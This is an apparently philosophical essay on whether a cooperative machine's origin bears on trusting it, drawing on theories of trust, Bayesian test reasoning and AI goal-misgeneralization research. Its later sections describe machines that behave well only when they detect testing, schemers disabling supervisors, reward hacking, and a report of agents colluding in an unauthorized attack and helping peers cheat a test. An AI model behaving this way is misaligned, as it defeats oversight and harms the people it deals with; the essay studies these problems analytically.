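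This method works only if people can read the model's reasoning and that reasoning is related to its choice. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor. This makes a kind remark in the model's reasoning weaker evidence of kindness, but it doesn't mean the model's motives are worse.

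## Whether a cooperative machine's origin matters for trusting it

The moves and stated reasons of language-model agents are weak evidence of their motives, so someone deciding whether to trust a cooperative machine might look instead at how it became cooperative. For example, a shop owner who wants a machine to manage her stock and pay her suppliers could ask whether it evolved in games that rewarded cooperation or whether engineers trained it some other way. What she needs to find out depends on whether she wants to trust the machine or only rely on it.

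### Reliance and trust

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier describes trust as reliance on another's good will. Suppose someone has been poisoning food in the local shop, but we may have to keep buying food there. We may rely on the new security guards to frighten the poisoner off, and on the shopkeeper to check his shelves because he wants to protect his profits. But we trust the shopkeeper only if we think he also wants his customers to be safe.

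Baier thinks we can see the difference between trust and reliance in how we react when things go wrong. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they relied on his habits and not on his good will towards them. A player can rely completely on tit for tat, which is even more regular than Kant, but it can't betray anyone.

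The political scientist Russell Hardin thought self-interest could be enough for trust. His definition in *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), quoted by InterPARES Trust, is that I trust you if I think you value our relationship and therefore have your own reasons to take my interests into account. Hardin called this "encapsulated interest", because your interests then include mine. A supplier who hopes for my business next year has this kind of reason to send me good flour now.

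The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* objects that Hardin has described only reliability. In its example, an employer treats his female employees well and looks after most of their interests because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. They would not call him trustworthy if they knew his reason.

Baier's account has problems too, since we often trust strangers without assuming that they wish us well. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, Katherine Hawley holds that the difference between trust and reliance depends on whether we think the other person has made a commitment, and has nothing to do with motives.

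A machine that cooperates only to earn more points later could satisfy Hardin's definition for as long as it expected to meet the same partner again, but it would never satisfy Baier's. The difference should matter to the shop owner even if she doesn't care which definition is right, because a machine that meets only Hardin's has no reason to pay a supplier who is about to retire.

### Two identical machines

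Suppose two machines are physically identical but have different origins. One descends from thousands of generations of programs that played repeated games, in which those that reciprocated cooperation left more copies. The other was built by accident on a faulty assembly line. Because the machines are identical, they would act the same way in any situation, or with the same probabilities if chance affects their moves. Is there any reason to trust one more than the other?

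Some theories imply that origin can matter in itself. Fischer and Ravizza (2012), in *Taking Responsibility*, argue that moral responsibility is "essentially historical". On their view, someone is responsible for an act only if it comes from a way of making decisions that responds to reasons and that she has at some point made her own by taking responsibility for it. Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, explains that people usually do this during their moral education, when they learn as children that their choices affect the world and that others may fairly praise or resent them for those choices. A woman whose decision came from a secret brain implant has not taken responsibility for the process that produced it, even if the decision feels like hers.

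This is a theory of responsibility, but it also affects whom we can trust if Baier is right that anyone we trust can betray us. If only a responsible agent can betray anyone, and responsibility requires a certain past, then we can trust only agents with that past.

The theory still gives us little reason to prefer the evolved machine. Losing points for defecting did not give its ancestors a moral education, because nobody resented them and they did not need to believe that resentment would be fair. If both machines later worked with people who praised and blamed them, they could take responsibility in the same way.

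An unusual origin need not prevent this. *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* discusses a man called Plum, whose actions other people cause. Fischer accepts that Plum can be responsible if they designed him at the start of his life, but not if they manipulate him directly when he acts. Other philosophers think responsibility depends only on what a person is like now, for example on whether her values fit together. They would treat the two machines alike from the start.

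History matters in itself for some moral questions. If the evolved machine borrowed a ladder from Ann last week, it may owe her a ladder. The accidental machine owes her nothing, although its memory contains an identical record of the loan. But this difference comes from the borrowing, so it would be the same if engineers had built the evolved machine by hand.

A rival position is that a machine's origin does not matter once we know its present motives. This seems right for predicting what the machines will do. If we know that the evolved machine cares about its partners, we know that the accidental one cares just as much, and we have the same reason to expect it to keep cooperating. Rejecting either machine solely because of its origin would be an instance of the genetic fallacy.

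However, the shop owner doesn't know the machines' motives, and on a third view, origin matters because it is evidence of them. Suppose she hasn't yet found out that the machines are identical. If she learns that one evolved in games where cooperation was rewarded and the other came from a faulty assembly line, she has some reason to expect the first to cooperate but almost no idea what to expect from the second.

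Suppose an engineer shows her that the two machines are identical. Whatever she learned about the evolved machine from its history now also applies to the accidental one, which never had that history. This is easy to explain if a machine's origin matters only as evidence. In the same way, we can learn which lock a copied key opens by finding out which lock the original was made for.

Someone who treats a machine's origin as evidence of its motives can agree that origin stops mattering once we know those motives. In practice, people disagree about how well we can know them without looking at the machine's history.

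Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, points out that we hold one another responsible based on how people appear to us, since we can't inspect their minds. He proposes treating machines in a similar way, so he would not consider their origins or hidden motives. Okamoto (2023), in *Clockwork Courage*, defends "virtual virtues" for robots, which serve the well-being of the people a robot affects rather than the robot's own happiness. Okamoto suggests that it may be enough if the people evaluating a robot accept that it appears virtuous.

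A machine's apparent character may be enough to decide how to respond when it insults a customer. It is less useful for deciding whether to give the machine access to the company's money, because a machine can appear kind in every situation we have seen and behave quite differently in a new one.

### What a thousand rounds of cooperation show

We can work out how much the shop owner learns from watching a machine cooperate. Suppose she considers only two possibilities: the machine is prudential, or it is other-regarding and cares about its partners. She starts with even odds. After each observation, she should update them as follows:

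new odds = old odds × (probability of the observation if the machine is other-regarding ÷ probability if it is prudential).

Suppose both motives lead the machine to cooperate in every round of the games in which it evolved. She watches 1,000 rounds, and the machine cooperates in all of them. Each round multiplies the odds by 1/1, so they are still even at the end. The same is true if the machine sometimes makes mistakes, as long as it makes them equally often with either motive. If it cooperates 99 percent of the time either way, each time it cooperates multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.99, which is also 1.

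Then she finds a situation in which an other-regarding machine would cooperate with probability 0.9 and a prudential one with probability 0.1. If the machine cooperates, the odds that it is other-regarding rise to nine to one, and she learns more about its motive from this one test than from the previous 1,000 rounds.

| What she observes | Probability if other-regarding | Probability if prudential | Odds that it is other-regarding, starting from even |
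|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 cooperative rounds, with no difference between the motives | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 1,000 cooperative rounds, where a prudential machine would defect once in 1,000 rounds on average | 1 | 0.37 | 2.7 to 1 |
| Cooperation in the test | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 to 1 |
| Defection in the test | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 to 9 |
| Cooperation in a test that a prudential machine usually recognises | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 to 1 |

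The second row shows that a long record can be useful if the motives lead to even slightly different behaviour. The probability that a prudential machine cooperates for 1,000 rounds is then 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The last row shows that the owner learns almost nothing from good behaviour in an otherwise good test if a prudential machine can usually tell that someone is testing it, because it will then behave well.

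A machine that chose its moves by tossing a coin would almost certainly have defected during the 1,000 rounds, so the owner can rule that out. She has excellent evidence that she can rely on the machine in games like those, but the rounds don't show why it cooperates.

The machine's origin can affect the odds she starts with. Suppose she learns that the process that made it produces four prudential machines for each other-regarding one. After the machine passes one test, the odds are 9 to 4 in favour of an other-regarding motive, or about 69 percent, compared with 90 percent if she had started with even odds. After it passes a second, independent test, they are 81 to 4, or about 95 percent, compared with 99 percent. The more good tests it passes, the less its origin matters. With enough of them, she would be almost in the position of someone who knows the machine's motives and can ignore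 its history.

Real tests rarely provide such convenient numbers. A machine motivated by concern for others may fail because it misunderstands what its partner needs, and a self-interested one may pass because it is cautious, like a knave who never steals in case someone is watching. A machine may also cooperate out of habit rather than from either motive.

### Why selection can leave motives mixed

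If two motives always lead to the same behaviour, selection for that behaviour can't favour one over the other. Suppose half of a population is prudential and half is other-regarding, and everyone cooperates. Everyone earns the population's average of 3 points a round, so under replicator dynamics neither type becomes more common. Chance may eventually eliminate either type. If one motive takes fewer resources, for example because it requires less calculation, selection may favour it for that reason, regardless of how agents with that motive would behave elsewhere.

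Researchers have found the same problem in training machines. In an example from *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), an agent learns to judge whether code is correct, using labels that are always right. It may learn to give the correct answer or the answer a human engineer would give. Both policies are perfect during training, and they give different answers only when the agent later sees code that would fool the engineer. The paper proves more generally that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may leave an agent with the wrong one.

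*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) gives a simpler example, in which a simulated mouse earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. If the cheese is always in the corner, a mouse that heads for the corner does as well as one that looks for cheese. The researchers tested several training methods and many mixtures of mazes, and every method produced mice that scored well when the cheese was in the corner. They had to put the cheese somewhere else to find out which goal a mouse had learned.

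For a cooperative machine, moving the cheese means removing the reasons that a selfish player has to cooperate. One of those reasons is the threat of sanctions. Suppose the chance of another round is 0.9, and the machine's partner will stop cooperating for good if it notices a defection. By defecting once, the machine gains 2 points. If the partner notices, the machine gets 1 point instead of 3 in every later round, for an average loss of

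2 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 18 points.

If the partner notices with probability s, defecting once is worthwhile when 18s < 2, or s < 1/9. A prudential machine that has always cooperated with watchful partners should therefore start cheating when fewer than one in nine partners would notice.

Greater power can have the same effect even if the partner notices everything. Suppose the machine becomes able to earn x points a round on its own. Losing its partner then reduces its total by only 9 × (3 − x) points on average, so it gains by defecting once x is above about 2.8. An other-regarding machine has a reason to cooperate that doesn't depend on s or x. If it gives its partner's points the same weight as its own, it won't take an extra 2 points when its partner would lose 3 as a result.

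A machine's record of cooperating with equals is poor evidence of how it will behave when it is much stronger than the people around it, because the games in which it evolved may never have included a partner who couldn't retaliate.

### Inferring motives from training

Someone who knows how a machine was trained can sometimes say more about its motives than someone who has only watched it. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes one method, which is to look for patterns of thought that would have led a system to act in ways that caused training to preserve those patterns. Several motives could fit. A system might want high scores for their own sake. It might want to survive training so it can pursue an unrelated goal later, which researchers call scheming. Or it might have a jumble of smaller aims that happened to score well.

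All three would lead to the same behaviour in training, so this method can list possible motives but can't identify which one a system has. The list still helps people decide what to test. For example, a schemer might try to disable its supervisors once it has a real chance of succeeding, whereas a system with a jumble of aims is unlikely to carry out such an unfamiliar plan competently. According to the post, though, the method leaves out how a system's motives might change when it reflects on them, or when many systems influence one another after training.

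A machine's earlier training could also matter if it affects what the machine does later. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this by training some agents to pursue one object and others to pursue two different objects in successive stages. The researchers then put the agents in new surroundings with two objects and count how often they choose each. If agents that behaved alike at the end of training choose differently because of their earlier training, knowing their history helps an observer predict what they will do.

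*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) provides stronger evidence that the same behaviour can have different consequences depending on how a system learned it. The researchers trained language models on tasks that allowed reward hacking, or getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Models that learned to hack also behaved worse in other tests. But when the training prompts presented hacking as acceptable, the models did about as well in those tests as models that had never learned to hack. Observing only the hacking would not have revealed this difference.

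The same study also gives a reason not to rely on what a model says it believes. The researchers trained a model on invented documents to convince it that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour. The model expressed this belief when they asked it directly, and even when they argued against it. But when it learned to hack, its behaviour still got worse in other ways. A machine might similarly learn to say that it values honest dealing without treating people much more honestly.

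A machine's training history may also help show whom it has learned to cooperate with. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated OpenAI's agents for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the agents had cooperated in an unauthorized attack on the company Hugging Face. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the others cheat on a test, and their reasoning expressed a general inclination to help their "peers".

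A disposition to help other agents therefore differs from a disposition to help people, and the first can make agents more dangerous when they share a bad aim. The shop owner's test should involve a supplier or a customer, since a machine that makes sacrifices for its copies might still cheat either one.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced an agent's misbehaviour, and whether a developer's planned remedy would address the cause. The misbehaviour's origin is therefore useful evidence for choosing a remedy. If a reward for helping other agents produced the problem, the developer can change the reward and test whether the behaviour changes. Agents punished only for attacking one company may learn only to leave that company alone.

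### The case for trusting prudential cooperators

Perhaps the shop owner is asking for too much. She keeps her money in the bank without knowing whether the manager cares about her. Banks have auditors, customers can go to court, and a manager who steals may lose his job. Institutions like these are designed to work even when nobody knows people's motives.

Inspections and fines can work for a prudential machine too. Suppose it would gain 10 euros by cheating a customer, and inspectors catch one cheat in five. Any fine above 50 euros makes cheating unprofitable on average, because the expected loss is more than 0.2 × 50 = 10 euros. If inspectors catch only one cheat in ten, the fine has to exceed 100 euros. As long as the machine wants to keep its money, the owner can make this calculation without knowing whether it cares about her customers.

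A machine with purely moral motives may be harder to correct. If it cares about its customers but wrongly believes that a medicine is good for them, it may keep selling the medicine despite the fines. Baier gives the milder example of a babysitter who decides the nursery would look better in purple and paints it. She may mean well, but she has taken charge of something nobody entrusted to her. Concern for others can also make an agent easier to exploit, since confidence tricksters rely on their victims' kindness.

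This is a good argument against choosing machines by their kindness alone. It doesn't show that a prudential motive is better in general, because a prudential machine can have false beliefs too. If it wrongly thinks nobody inspects the accounts, it will cheat, but an other-regarding machine with the same belief may not.

A machine can also have both good motives and good incentives. Hardin (2004) points out that people in a small, close society may have both moral and selfish reasons to cooperate, because others punish those who don't do their share. Either reason would be enough alone. The owner is safer with a machine that has both reasons than with one that has only one. But when both would lead to the same act, she can't tell from the act whether the machine has both.

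The case for trusting a machine that cooperates out of prudence is weakest where a moral motive would lead it to act differently. A fine is no use against a machine that can hide its cheating or refuse to pay, and inspectors may not be able to check work they don't understand. Gauthier's constrained maximizer is supposed to keep her word without any inspector, but others can rely on this only if they can partly see her disposition. The owner of a machine stronger than the institutions around it would have to be fairly sure of its motives before giving it that power, since she might not be able to take the power back.

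The owner can't become sure of the machine by supervising it constantly, because she would never see what it does unwatched. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the more we monitor and constrain someone, the less we are trusting them. Parents sometimes lend a teenager the car before they are confident that he will take care of it, partly in the hope that he will become more responsible. The owner could start the same way, by letting the machine handle small sums without checking every payment. If she checks later, she will learn something about its motives only if it didn't expect her to check.
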